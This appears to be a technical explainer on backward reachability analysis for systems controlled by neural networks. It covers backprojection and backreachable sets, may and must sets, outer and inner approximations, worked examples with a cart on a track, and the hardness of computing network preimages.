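# Backward reachability for systems controlled by neural networks

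## Checking safety from the unsafe states backward

Backward reachability analysis checks whether a controlled system, such as an aircraft or a mobile robot, can enter an unsafe state. It starts from the unsafe states and computes which earlier states lead into them. If the system does not start in one of those earlier states, it is safe. Control engineers have studied reachability for decades, mostly on systems without neural networks. In the 2020s, several groups extended the backward version to systems controlled by neural networks.

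A state is the full list of numbers that describes a system at one moment, typically positions, angles and velocities. The backward computation starts from a set of states called the target set, which the system should stay out of when the aim is safety. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two cruising aircraft, where the target set holds every state in which they are less than five miles apart horizontally, the separation that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires. A target set can also be a goal, such as a landing zone, in which case the analysis finds the states that lead to it.

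Neural controllers handle complicated nonlinear systems and run fast. But *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual training procedures don't provide the safety guarantees that engineers can usually derive for classical controllers, and that a network that tests well can still react badly to a small change in its input. Simulation helps to find such failures but cannot rule them out, because a continuous range contains infinitely many starting states and an engineer can simulate only some of them.

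### The closed loop and the two checks

The plant is the physical system under control, written as a rule for the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x(t) is the state at time step t and u(t) is the control input, such as a steering angle or a thrust. In the simplest case the rule is linear, f(x, u) = Ax + Bu + c, where the matrices A and B and the vector c are known.

A feedforward neural network, π, computes the control input from the state. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last layer has no activation function, so a network with one hidden layer is π(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Putting π(x) in the place of u closes the loop:

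x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

Plant and network together form a neural feedback loop. In this basic model there is no noise, so every state has exactly one successor.

The safety question is whether any trajectory of the loop that starts in an initial set X₀ enters an unsafe set T within a horizon of N steps. The horizon is finite partly to make this question decidable. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) note in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* that for many types of system no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether a state is reachable, and that a finite horizon removes this obstacle in some cases.

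The forward check computes forward reachable sets, starting with the whole initial set, R₀ = X₀. Each Rₜ₊₁ contains the successor of every state in Rₜ. The system is safe if none of R₀, R₁, …, R_N overlaps T.

Let Pₖ be the set of states from which the closed loop is in the unsafe set T after exactly k steps, with P₀ = T. The system is safe for N steps if none of P₀, P₁, …, P_N overlaps the initial set X₀.

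The two checks agree when the sets are exact. A trajectory that leaves X₀ and arrives in T after k steps has its first state in both X₀ and Pₖ, and its last state in both Rₖ and T. Both checks therefore fail if such a trajectory exists and succeed otherwise. In *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (2007), Mitchell proved the equivalence for a much broader class of systems, including continuous ones with outside inputs, provided that safety has to hold for every possible input. The direction matters when a computer has to approximate the sets, as with a robot that may pass an obstacle on either side. It also affects how much computation the check needs.

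### Backreachable sets, backprojection sets and tubes

Suppose an engineer knows the plant and the control limits U, meaning the inputs that the actuators can deliver, but knows nothing about the controller. The backreachable set collects every state from which some admissible input leads into the target in one step:

B₁(T) = {x in X : f(x, u) is in T for some u in U}

The set X is the operating region, the part of the state space the system can actually be in. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) recommends this kind of set for controllers that are black boxes or do not exist yet.

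Once there is a trained network, the phrase "some u in U" gives way to the network's own output, and the result is the backprojection set:

P₁(T) = {x in X : f(x, π(x)) is in T}

Applying the same definition to P₁ gives P₂, and so on back to the horizon. If the network's outputs stay within the control limits, P₁ lies inside B₁. Rober and colleagues build their method on this containment. The backreachable set does not depend on the network, so they can bound it first and then analyze the network only over that region.

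The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which the system enters the unsafe set at any time within the horizon. For a neural feedback loop without disturbances, the tube is the union of P₀, P₁, …, P_N. When a controller can choose inputs to avoid the unsafe set, the tube can be larger than this union. Mitchell observes that from some states an input can carry the system into the unsafe set and out the other side before the final time. Such a state may lie outside the backward set for that final time even though no input avoids the unsafe set altogether.

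Papers use these terms differently. The definitions above follow Rober and colleagues. Everett and colleagues use "backward reachable set" for the set that depends only on control limits. They adapted their terms from robot motion planning, where LaValle (2020) uses "backprojection" with slightly different definitions. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) use "backward reachable set" for what Rober and colleagues call the backprojection set. Their method needs no bounds on the admissible inputs, so they do not need the older distinction between the two sets. They also let a disturbance perturb the next state, which gives each state several possible successors, so they separate the states that may reach the target from those that must. Bansal and colleagues use "backward reachable set" for the states from which a disturbance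 can force the system into the target whatever the controller does.

### One step by hand

Take a cart on a straight track. Its state is a single number x, its position, and the control input shifts it by up to one unit per step:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1

The operating region is −4 ≤ x ≤ 4. The controller is a network with one neuron,

π(x) = 1 − ½ ReLU(x)

and it brings the cart towards x = 2, where the output is zero and the cart stands still. Throughout the operating region the output stays within the control limits. A stretch of track from 0.5 to 1.5 is damaged, so the target set is the interval [0.5, 1.5].

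We first compute the backreachable set, which is the set of positions from which a shift of at most one unit can put the cart on the damaged stretch. These positions are at most one unit from the stretch, so B₁ = [−0.5, 2.5].

To find the backprojection set, we consider two cases for the neuron. If x ≤ 0, the ReLU is zero, so the network outputs 1 and the next position is x + 1. This is on the damaged stretch when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, but only −0.5 to 0 belongs to this case. If x > 0, the output is 1 − x/2 and the next position is 1 + x/2, which is on the damaged stretch when x is at most 1. Together, the two cases give P₁ = [−0.5, 1].

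So the backprojection set is half as long as the backreachable set. It leaves out the stretch from 1 to 2.5, where an admissible input would put the cart on the damaged track but the network outputs a different one. At x = 2, for example, an input of −1 would move the cart to 1, but the network outputs 0 and the cart stays at 2.

Repeating the calculation gives the following sets.

| Steps before entering the target | Backreachable set (any admissible inputs) | Backprojection set (the network's inputs) |
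|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−0.5, 2.5] | [−0.5, 1] |
| 2 | [−1.5, 3.5] | [−1.5, 0] |
| 3 | [−2.5, 4] | [−2.5, −1] |
| 4 | [−3.5, 4] | [−3.5, −2] |
| 5 | [−4, 4] | [−4, −3] |
| 6 | [−4, 4] | the single point −4 |
| 7 | [−4, 4] | empty |

After five steps, the backreachable set fills the whole operating region and is useless as a safety check. The backprojection sets stay narrow and eventually become empty. Once one is empty, those for all earlier times are empty too, so the computation can stop with an answer for every longer horizon. In an earlier conference paper, *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and How (2022) say this takes less computation than forward analysis, which has to compute a set for each step up to the horizon. Stopping early requires the computed set to be empty as well, and if the approximation is too loose, it may not be.

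The tube for any horizon of five steps or more is [−4, 1.5]. A cart that starts in this interval will cross the damaged stretch, and one that starts to the right of 1.5 never will.

### Shapes and optimisation problems

Each of the cart's sets is an interval, which a program can store as two numbers. With several state variables, a set can have a complicated outline, so the program has to store it as a simpler shape. A box gives each variable its own lower and upper limit, which in the plane makes a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. A polytope is a bounded region defined by linear inequalities, Ax ≤ b, or equivalently the convex hull of finitely many corner points. In the plane, any convex polygon is a polytope. Zonotopes are more general than boxes but less general than polytopes. A zonotope contains every point that can be reached from its centre by adding a fixed set of vectors,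 called generators, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. It is always symmetric about its centre, so no triangle is a zonotope, though some hexagons are.

Representations that can describe more kinds of shapes take more storage. Althoff and colleagues count 42 numbers for a box-shaped region in six dimensions stored as a zonotope, 84 as a list of inequalities and 384 as a list of corners. Storing the box as two limits per variable takes only 12, but boxes fit badly around anything slanted or curved. All of these representations describe only convex sets, whereas a backprojection set can be nonconvex or have holes, so a single convex shape around it also includes the gaps.

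Finding the limits of a box is an optimisation problem. Maximising x subject to 0.5 ≤ x + u ≤ 1.5, −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 and −4 ≤ x ≤ 4 gives the right-hand end of the cart's backreachable set, 2.5, and minimising x under the same constraints gives the left-hand end, −0.5. Both problems are linear programs (LPs), meaning that the quantity to optimise and the constraints are linear, and solvers are fast even on large instances. A box in n dimensions takes 2n such problems, one minimum and one maximum per state variable.

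The backprojection set is harder to compute because linear constraints alone cannot exactly describe the bend in a ReLU. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) describes it exactly by adding a whole-number variable for each neuron, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. For each fixed choice of these variables, the rest of the problem is linear. In the worst case, the number of combinations the solver must check doubles with every neuron, reaching about 10¹⁵ for a network with fifty of them. Rober and colleagues use MILPs for nonlinear plants. For linear plants they still use LPs, replacing the network with linear upper and lower bounds, which gives a looser set. Since they regard exact backprojection sets as computationally intractable for both kinds of plant, they compute outer approximations, which are guaranteed to contain the true set. For a goal set, the useful approximation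 is an inner one, which the true set contains.

### What the backward sets depend on

The backward sets Pₖ depend on the plant, the network, the target and the operating region, but not on the initial set X₀, so one computation serves every initial set inside the operating region. Once the cart's tube has been computed, an engineer can clear a start in [2, 4] and reject one in [−3, −2] by comparing intervals. The engineer can also see from the tube that the cart may start anywhere to the right of 1.5. Similarly, one forward computation serves every unsafe set. Everett and colleagues therefore base the choice of direction on which of the two sets is known in advance and which changes often. The backward direction suits a robot that starts each job from a different place among fixed walls, while the forward direction suits one that always leaves the same dock and meets new obstacles every day.

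Backward analysis relies more on an assumed operating region than forward analysis does, because the initial set in forward analysis already consists of realistic states. A target set usually restricts some variables and leaves others open. Suppose an obstacle occupies one metre of road and a time step lasts a tenth of a second. A car 100 metres away is in the backprojection set if its speed is 1,000 metres per second, and nothing in the description of the obstacle excludes that speed. If the operating region caps speed at 10 metres per second, the car can hit the obstacle in one step only from within a metre of it. Rober and colleagues also use velocity to make this point, and they assume a region that contains all possible previous states. Akinwande and colleagues do without control limits but still need an operating domain, which they describe as the region in which they expect the system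 to remain.

Expecting the system to stay within the region does not prove that it will. If the real system can leave and come back, the backward sets miss every trajectory that does so, and a starting state that passes the check may still lead to the unsafe set. The region's limits therefore need their own justification, such as a top speed that the engine cannot exceed. Very wide limits are safer, but they can let unrealistic states back into the computed sets, and the check may then reject safe starting states.

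## What outer and inner approximations each prove

The linear bounds that replace the network in an LP are a relaxation of it, with π_L(x) ≤ π(x) ≤ π_U(x) throughout a stated region of states. In the relaxed system, a state x has a range S(x) of possible successors, one for each control input between the bounds. This range always contains the true successor, f(x, π(x)).

Rober and colleagues define two backward sets from this range:

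outer: O₁(T) = {x in X : some state in S(x) is in T}

inner: I₁(T) = {x in X : every state in S(x) is in T}

A state x is in the outer set O₁ if some state in S(x) lies in T, and in the inner set I₁ if every state in S(x) does. If the network drives x into T, the true successor is a state in S(x) that lies in T, so x is in O₁. The outer set therefore contains the whole backprojection set P₁. If every state in S(x) is in T, the true successor is too, so I₁ lies inside P₁. For nonlinear plants, Rober and colleagues bound the plant's rule instead of the network, and the same argument applies.

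Take the cart again, with its damaged stretch from 0.5 to 1.5. Between x = −2 and x = 4, the network's output is at least (1 − x)/3 and at most 1. This region covers the backreachable set, so the bounds hold wherever one step can matter. The relaxed cart can move from x to any position between (1 + 2x)/3 and 1 + x. Some of these positions are on the damaged stretch if x is between −0.5 and 1.75, and all of them are if x is between 0.25 and 0.5. The true backprojection set lies in between:

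[0.25, 0.5] ⊂ [−0.5, 1] ⊂ [−0.5, 1.75]

### Alarms and proofs

A cart that starts outside the outer set, such as at 2.5, cannot be on the damaged stretch one step later. A start inside the outer set raises an alarm, which may be false. For example, in the relaxed model a cart that starts at 1.6 can land on 1.4, but the real cart moves to 1.8 and never touches the stretch. An engineer can respond to an alarm by tightening the bounds or simulating the system from the suspect states.

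The inner set can disprove safety. If the initial set includes 0.3, it overlaps the inner set, so at least one start leads onto the damaged stretch, and one is enough to make the system unsafe. But an initial set that misses the inner set may still be dangerous. The cart at 0 is outside the inner set, yet it moves to 1, in the middle of the stretch. This is why Rober and colleagues rule out inner approximations for certifying safety.

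Now suppose the stretch is a charging pad that the cart should reach. Every start has to arrive, so the whole initial set must lie inside the inner set, not just overlap it. Everett and colleagues use this test for goals. An outer approximation cannot confirm arrival, since the cart at 1.6 is inside it and misses the pad. It can only confirm that a start fails to reach the pad within the horizon, which is the case if the start lies outside the outer set for every step up to the horizon.

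Poor approximations make these tests inconclusive, but a successful test is still correct. For example, the whole operating region is a valid outer approximation of any backprojection set, and the empty set is a valid inner one.

### Sets that may or must reach the target

Disturbances such as wind give the real system a range of successors too. Akinwande and colleagues describe them by

next(x) = {x + (g(x) + π(x) + ε)·δ : ε in E}

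where g(x) is the plant's own rate of change, E is the set of possible disturbances and δ is the length of a time step. Let next(x, k) be the set of states that the system can occupy exactly k steps after x. There are then two backward sets even when nothing is approximated:

may_k(T) = {x : next(x, k) ∩ T ≠ ∅}

must_k(T) = {x : next(x, k) ⊆ T}

From a state in may_k(T), some sequence of disturbances puts the system in T after k steps. From a state in must_k(T), every sequence does. Without disturbances both sets equal P_k. With a goal set G, an unsafe set T and a horizon of N steps, the paper states four properties:

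- Forward reach: for every x in X₀ there is a t ≤ N with next(x, t) ⊆ G.
- Forward avoid: for every t ≤ N, next(X₀, t) ∩ T = ∅.
- Backward reach: there is a t ≤ N with X₀ ⊆ must_t(G).
- Backward avoid: for every t ≤ N, may_t(T) ∩ X₀ = ∅.

The two avoid properties are again equivalent. The backward reach property is stricter than the forward one because it requires a single arrival time for the whole initial set. Without disturbance, a cart that starts at −1.5 is on the charging pad at steps 2 and 3, while one that starts at 1 is there only at steps 0 and 1. An initial set containing both points fails the backward property, even though each cart is on the pad at some step. Checking X₀ against the union of the must sets removes this difference.

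A program needs an outer approximation of the may sets to verify the avoid property and an inner approximation of the must sets to verify the reach property. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a shorter paper from earlier the same year, defines only the must set and uses it for both properties. Under disturbances, a dangerous system can satisfy that definition of avoidance. Suppose a disturbance can shift the cart by up to 0.6 in either direction. Its possible next positions then span 1.2 units, but the damaged stretch is only one unit long, so must₁(T) is empty. Every start therefore passes the one-step test, including 0, from which the undisturbed cart lands in the middle of the stretch. The correct set, may₁(T), is [−1.1, 2.2]. The paper's algorithm avoids this flaw because its optimisation problem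 lets the solver pick ε, so the resulting box contains the may set.

In robot motion planning, *Backprojections* (LaValle, 2020) calls the may and must sets weak and strong backprojections. In its example on the integers, a robot moves one, two or three places to the right, and its goal is {−1, 0, 1}. The weak backprojection for this action is {−4, −3, −2, −1, 0} and the strong one is {−2}. For any single goal state, the strong backprojection is empty because the robot can never be sure of landing exactly there. A program can split a target into pieces and unite their may sets without losing any states. Uniting their must sets is still sound, but here it would lose −2, the only state from which the robot is certain to reach the goal.

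### Forced states, the network's states and possible states

Control inputs also come with quantifiers. Replacing "some" by "every" in the definition of the backreachable set B₁ gives the set of forced states:

F₁(T) = {x in X : f(x, u) is in T for every u in U}

If the network's outputs stay within the control limits, the three sets are nested:

F₁(T) ⊆ P₁(T) ⊆ B₁(T)

The only new part of this ordering is that F₁ lies inside P₁. Every admissible input takes a forced state to T, and the network's output is an admissible input, so every forced state is in P₁. The ordering also holds over k steps, because the inputs the network produces along a trajectory form an admissible sequence.

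The outer two sets are standard tools in control engineering. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) computes versions of both with disturbances. It uses the forced states when the target is unsafe, and the states that a controller can steer into the target when the target is a goal. Neither set describes a particular network. For the cart, F₁ is empty because the inputs span two units and the damaged stretch spans only one. An engineer who mistook F₁ for the backprojection set would declare every start safe, including 0. The empty set shows only that some controller could keep the cart off the stretch for that step, which the installed network does not do.

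Using B₁ in place of the backprojection set only adds false alarms when the target is unsafe, but when the target is a goal, it causes the more serious error of certifying states that never reach the goal. For example, B₁ contains x = 2 because the cart could reach the charging pad from there, but under this network it never does.

The wording in papers makes such mistakes easy to make. Akinwande and colleagues describe the backreachable sets of earlier work as states that reach a target "under any admissible control". Here "any" must mean "some", because "every" would define the forced states. Rober and colleagues write at one point that outer approximations show whether states are guaranteed to reach an obstacle, but their formula supports only "could reach". Wetzlinger and Althoff found that authors also disagree about "minimal" and "maximal" backward reachable sets, which can differ in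 whether the control or the disturbance comes first. They name their own sets after the quantifiers instead.

### Worst-case and best-case inputs

Mitchell worked out which sets answer the safety question for a system with one input. The equivalence of forward and backward checks is part of Mitchell's Proposition 3, which covers a worst-case input: the system is safe only if no input can carry it from X₀ into T. Safety is then equivalent to each of four conditions, in all of which the input makes the sets as large as possible:

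- every forward set up to the horizon misses T;
- the forward tube misses T;
- every backward set up to the horizon misses X₀;
- the backward tube misses X₀.

A forward tube, like a backward one, covers all times up to the horizon. This proposition applies to a neural feedback loop because, once the network is fixed, the disturbance is the only input left.

A best-case input is the right assumption when the engineer has yet to choose a controller. By Proposition 4, every initial state in X₀ has some input that keeps the system out of T for the whole horizon exactly when the backward tube of forced states is disjoint from X₀. The sets of forced states for single times give a weaker test. They are all disjoint from X₀ if every initial state has such an input, but they can also be disjoint from it when some initial state has none.

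For example, a vehicle starts in cell 0 of a road divided into numbered cells and moves forward one or two cells per step, as the driver chooses. Cells 2 and 3 are damaged. If the vehicle first moves two cells, it is in cell 2 after one step. If it first moves one cell, it is in cell 2 or 3 after two steps. The driver cannot avoid the damage, so cell 0 is in the tube. But cell 0 is not in the forced set for any number of steps, because the vehicle could be in cell 1 after one step and in cell 4 or beyond after two or more.

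The difference is the order of the quantifiers. In slides on the paper, Mitchell explains that the time comes first in the fixed-time sets, so the driver can pick an input to suit it. In the tube, the time comes last and may depend on the input. May sets use only "some" quantifiers, so the order makes no difference and the union of the fixed-time sets equals the tube.

A system can be certain to reach its goal even if its starting state is in no must set. If the vehicle starts in cell 0, the wind decides whether it moves one cell or two at each step, and the goal is cells 2 and 3, then the vehicle is certain to visit the goal within two steps, but cell 0 is in no must set. Both reach properties above fail here, so a program that checks them can miss a goal that the system is sure to reach.

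Proposition 5 concerns forward sets and tubes under a best-case input, which contain the states that trajectories from X₀ reach whatever the input. They don't show whether a safe input exists. In Mitchell's example, a point moves right at unit speed while the input moves it up or down at no more than unit speed. The starts lie between 0 and 2 horizontally and the target between 5 and 7. If the target extends from −2 to 2 vertically, the point can steer around it from every start. The forward tube nevertheless overlaps this target when the starts extend from −4 to 4 vertically, which wrongly suggests danger. If the starts extend from −2 to 2 and the target from −4 to 4, the tube stops short of the target even though the point cannot get around it from (2, 0).

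The forward tube contains a state if every input brings some start there, even if the start differs from one input to the next. The tube can therefore reach the target even when every start has an input that avoids it. The backward tube fixes the start before the input, as the safety question requires.

### Chaining steps

When a program uses each computed set as the target for the next step back, the guarantees still hold as long as the approximations are all outer or all inner.

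If T is an unsafe set, let O₀ = T and make each Oₖ₊₁ contain may₁(Oₖ). Then Oₖ contains may_k(T) for every k. This is true for k = 0. Suppose it is true for k, and let x be a state in may_{k+1}(T). Some successor y of x is in may_k(T), and therefore in Oₖ. So x is in may₁(Oₖ), and therefore in Oₖ₊₁. The same induction works for backreachable sets, with control inputs in place of disturbances.

For a goal set G, let I₀ = G and let each Iₖ₊₁ be a subset of must₁(Iₖ). Then Iₖ is a subset of must_k(G) for every k, by induction. This holds for k = 0 because I₀ = G. If it holds for k and x is in Iₖ₊₁, then every successor of x is in Iₖ, so every trajectory from x is in G after k + 1 steps, and x is in must_{k+1}(G).

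Replacing a set with a simpler shape must keep it an outer or inner approximation, whichever it was. Drawing a box around an outer set keeps the proof valid, but drawing one around an inner set may add states that miss the goal, and that error carries into every set computed from it. Switching between outer and inner approximations partway through also invalidates the proof. For example, an inner step taken from an outer set yields states that are certain to enter that outer set, but some of them may never reach the target.

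The table lists the conclusions available once a program has computed the sets for every step up to N. In each row, a failed test proves nothing.

| Computed sets | Test | What success proves |
|---|---|---|
| Outer approximations of may_k(T), T unsafe | All of them miss X₀ | No start leads to T within N steps |
| Inner approximations of must_k(T), T unsafe | At least one overlaps X₀ | Some start leads to T whatever the disturbance |
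| Inner approximations of must_k(G), G a goal | At least one contains all of X₀ | Every start leads to G |
| Outer approximations of may_k(G), G a goal | Some start lies outside all of them | That start does not lead to G within N steps |

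## Why a neural network cannot simply be run in reverse

The one-step backprojection set, or preimage of the target set, contains all the states that the closed loop maps into the target. For systems without neural networks, as Rober and colleagues note, forward and backward analysis differ only by a change of variables, so an engineer can often reuse a forward tool. A neural network usually has no inverse that would allow this change of variables, because its activation functions and weight matrices can map different inputs to the same output. The closed loop can also send different states to the same successor, even if the plant never does so under a fixed input.

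### What a single layer loses

A ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged but outputs 0 for every other input. The preimage of the interval [0, 1] is therefore every number up to 1, so carrying a target set back through even one neuron can produce an infinitely large set. The hardtanh function, which clips its input to between −1 and 1, loses information in the same way at both ends. The smooth tanh curve never becomes completely flat, so each output comes from exactly one input. That helps little in practice, because outputs between 0.99 and 1 come from every input above about 2.65. The problem comes from flatness. Rober and colleagues attribute it to activation functions with a finite range, but the ReLU has an infinite range and is still many-to-one.

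Multiplying by a weight matrix can also lose information. A neuron that adds its two inputs outputs 1 for every point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Any matrix with fewer rows than columns likewise maps many inputs to the same output, and most controllers contain one because a vehicle has fewer actuators than state variables. A square matrix does the same if one row is a linear combination of the others.

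Extra neurons can make a ReLU layer one-to-one only if enough neurons are active at every input. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, use a criterion from Puthawala and colleagues. The on/off patterns of a ReLU layer divide its input space into regions, and the layer is one-to-one exactly when the weights of the active neurons have full rank in every region. A layer with d inputs therefore needs at least d active neurons in each region. The criterion allows the biases to be set to zero, in which case reversing the sign of an input swaps the active and inactive neurons, so the layer needs at least 2d neurons.

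### When the closed loop merges states

A many-to-one network can still give a one-to-one closed loop, because the next state depends on the current state directly as well as through the control input. For example, the cart's controller outputs 1 at every position up to zero, but the cart's next position always increases with its current position x, so no two positions have the same successor.

A steeper controller changes this. Give the same cart the network

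π(x) = 1 − 2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1)

which respects the control limits and steers towards x = 0.5. The damaged stretch is still [0.5, 1.5].

| Position x | Network output | Next position | Positions that lead to the damaged stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to 0 | 1 | x + 1 | [−0.5, 0] |
| 0 to 1 | 1 − 2x | 1 − x | [0, 0.5] |
| 1 to 4 | −1 | x − 1 | [1.5, 2.5] |

The backprojection set consists of two separate intervals, [−0.5, 0.5] and [1.5, 2.5]. The smallest interval containing both is [−0.5, 2.5], which is the whole backreachable set, so if a program stores one box per step, taking the network into account does not tighten the bound here.

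As x increases, the next position rises, falls, then rises again, so positions on either side of a turn can lead to the same next position. Similarly, according to *Transition from mode-locked periodic orbit to chaos* (2008), a continuous map of the plane with two linear pieces is non-invertible if the determinants of the pieces have opposite signs or one of them is zero.

Going back more steps can increase the number of pieces. For the steep controller, P₂ has three intervals, [−1.5, −0.5], [0.5, 1.5] and [2.5, 3.5], and P₃ has four. *Predicting the Complexity of Disconnected Basins of Attraction for a Noninvertible System* (Adomaitis, Kevrekidis and de la Llave, 1991) studies the same effect without a time limit. A basin of attraction is the set of states that eventually settle into a particular behaviour, and in the paper's two-dimensional system it can break up into "polka dots".

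### Why reversing time fails

The usual way to compute backward sets for a differential equation is to negate its right-hand side and run a forward algorithm on the result. Mitchell proved that this gives the correct sets provided that the reversed system has well-defined trajectories. Smooth differential equations satisfy this condition, but a system with a sampled controller may not, because the controller reads the state at the start of each step and holds its output until the next. For example, if the control input u shifts the state by u during a step, subtracting u recovers the earlier state when u is known. In the closed loop, however, u depends on that earlier state, which is what the backward computation has to find.

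If the steep controller updated its output continuously, the cart would obey dx/dt = π(x). Running this equation in reverse from the damaged stretch for one unit of time gives [0.5, 2.5]. This set excludes x = 0, but the sampled cart moves from 0 to 1, which is in the middle of the stretch. An engineer who relied on the reversed equation would therefore wrongly approve x = 0 as a safe starting point.

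Even without a network, replacing a continuous equation with discrete time steps can give a state more than one predecessor. Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, replace the equation dX/dt = X² + bX + c with steps of length τ along the current slope. Finding the previous state then means solving a quadratic equation, which can have two solutions. In their model of an oscillating chemical reaction, every state on the cycle has three predecessors. Shorter steps move the extra predecessors away from the region of interest.

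For example, with steps of length δ, the cart's next position is x + δπ(x), which has slope 1 − 2δ for x between 0 and 1. If δ is below one half, the slope is positive everywhere and the loop is one-to-one again. But covering the same period then takes more than twice as many steps, and the inverse still has to be found piece by piece.

### A preimage worked out by hand

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons,

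π(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

on the square where both inputs lie between −2 and 2. To find every input that gives an output between −1 and 1, take each on/off pattern in turn. Within a pattern the network is linear, so its part of the preimage is a polygon.

| Active neurons | Output | Part of the preimage | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | the square −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0, −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0 | 4 |
| first only | x₁ | the rectangle 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 |
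| second only | −x₂ | the rectangle −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 | 2 |
| both | x₁ − x₂ | the hexagon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2), (0, 1) | 3 |

The four polygons form one region that covers 11 of the square's 16 units of area. The region is not convex, because it contains (1, −2) and (2, 1) but not the point halfway between them, (1.5, −0.5), where the output is 1.5. Without the limits on the inputs, the region would be infinite. With a linear plant, the same method gives the backprojection set, because the next state is also linear in x within each pattern.

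The number of patterns determines how much work this takes. Each neuron in a first layer with two inputs defines a line in the plane, and m lines divide the plane into at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions. Fifty neurons give at most 1,276 patterns, far fewer than the roughly 10¹⁵ on/off combinations. With six inputs, the limit rises to about 18 million.

Depth can make the number grow much faster. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each further copy applied to the output doubles the number of rises and falls. After ten layers, with only twenty neurons in total, an output interval strictly between 0 and 1 has a preimage of 1,024 separate intervals. By comparison, a single layer of twenty neurons with one input has at most 21 linear pieces.

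This network is an extreme case. According to *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023), Hanin and Rolnick found in 2019 that deep ReLU networks have surprisingly few activation patterns for their number of neurons. Programs that enumerate the patterns depend on there being so few.

### How hard preimages are to compute

Even deciding whether a preimage is empty is hard. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that deciding whether any allowed input leads to an allowed output is NP-hard, even for networks with one layer and one output, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. The hard part is finding the right on/off pattern of the neurons. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) points out that once the pattern is known, an input that produces a given output can be found by solving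 a linear system. It also shows that without the pattern, deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete for four-layer networks with real inputs.

*MixCon* (2020) proves, under a similar assumption about randomised algorithms, that even approximately recovering the input of a two-layer ReLU network is hard. Limiting the operating region does not remove the difficulty either. Froese and colleagues show that verifying a two-layer network with one output is coNP-hard for every input region that contains an open set. They also show that testing whether a single ReLU layer is one-to-one is coNP-complete, although their algorithm for this is fast when the layer has few inputs.

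Measuring a preimage means counting the inputs in it. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, prove that counting the inputs that violate a safety property is #P-complete, and so as hard as counting the solutions of a logic formula. Their exact method keeps halving the input region until each part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For a two-input network, with inputs rounded to two decimals, it finds 8,951 violations among 10,201 points. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) cites the #P-hardness of exact preimages as the reason researchers turned to approximations.

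Some papers also derived exponential lower bounds on running time. Froese and colleagues did so for the one-to-one test, assuming the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) did so for exact inversion, assuming a stronger version of ETH. OpenAI refuted both hypotheses in October 2026, so these bounds are now unproven. They may still be true, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and the new algorithm does not extend to every NP problem. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory, so it brings no practical speed-up. The NP-hardness and #P-hardness results do not rely on ETH, so they still hold.

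### Networks designed to be invertible

Some architectures guarantee an inverse. NICE and real NVP split the input into two parts, a and b. In the simplest version, a layer outputs a and b + t(a), where t is an ordinary network. Subtracting t(a) recovers b, so t never has to be inverted. The i-ResNet computes x + r(x) and limits the weights so that r changes by less than its input does. The same condition made the cart's loop one-to-one with short steps. Cui and colleagues list the drawbacks of invertible networks: more computation, restrictions on the weights in the i-ResNet, an incomplete theory of which functions they can represent, and "exploding inverses", where a tiny change in the output corresponds to a huge change in the input.

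Using these architectures as controllers raises a further problem, because they have as many outputs as inputs, whereas a drone with six state variables may have only three control inputs. Adding three spare outputs would make the numbers match, but the plant would not use them, so the information they carry would still be lost.

Even an invertible controller would not guarantee an invertible closed loop. The controller π(x) = −x is its own inverse, but it sends the cart to 0 from every position between −1 and 1. Rober and colleagues reject relying on invertible architectures, or on training that encourages invertibility, because doing so would severely limit the systems they could analyse.

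Engineers can instead check an ordinary network after training. Cui and colleagues search a region for the two inputs that are farthest apart but give the same output. If the greatest distance is zero, the function is one-to-one there. For ReLU networks, this search is a mixed-integer linear program containing two copies of the network. For a random network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, they found that the function is one-to-one within 0.322 of the input −1, and that no other input within 0.553 gives the same output as −1. For the steep cart's loop, the search would return a distance of 2, because positions 0 and 2 both lead to 1.

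### Bounding the candidates first

Testing whether a single state belongs to the backprojection set is easy, because it only requires running the network forward, applying the plant's rule and checking whether the result is in the target. Most later methods build on this by first finding a bounded region that must contain every predecessor, then using forward analysis to rule out parts of it. In the method of Rober and colleagues, this region is the backreachable set.

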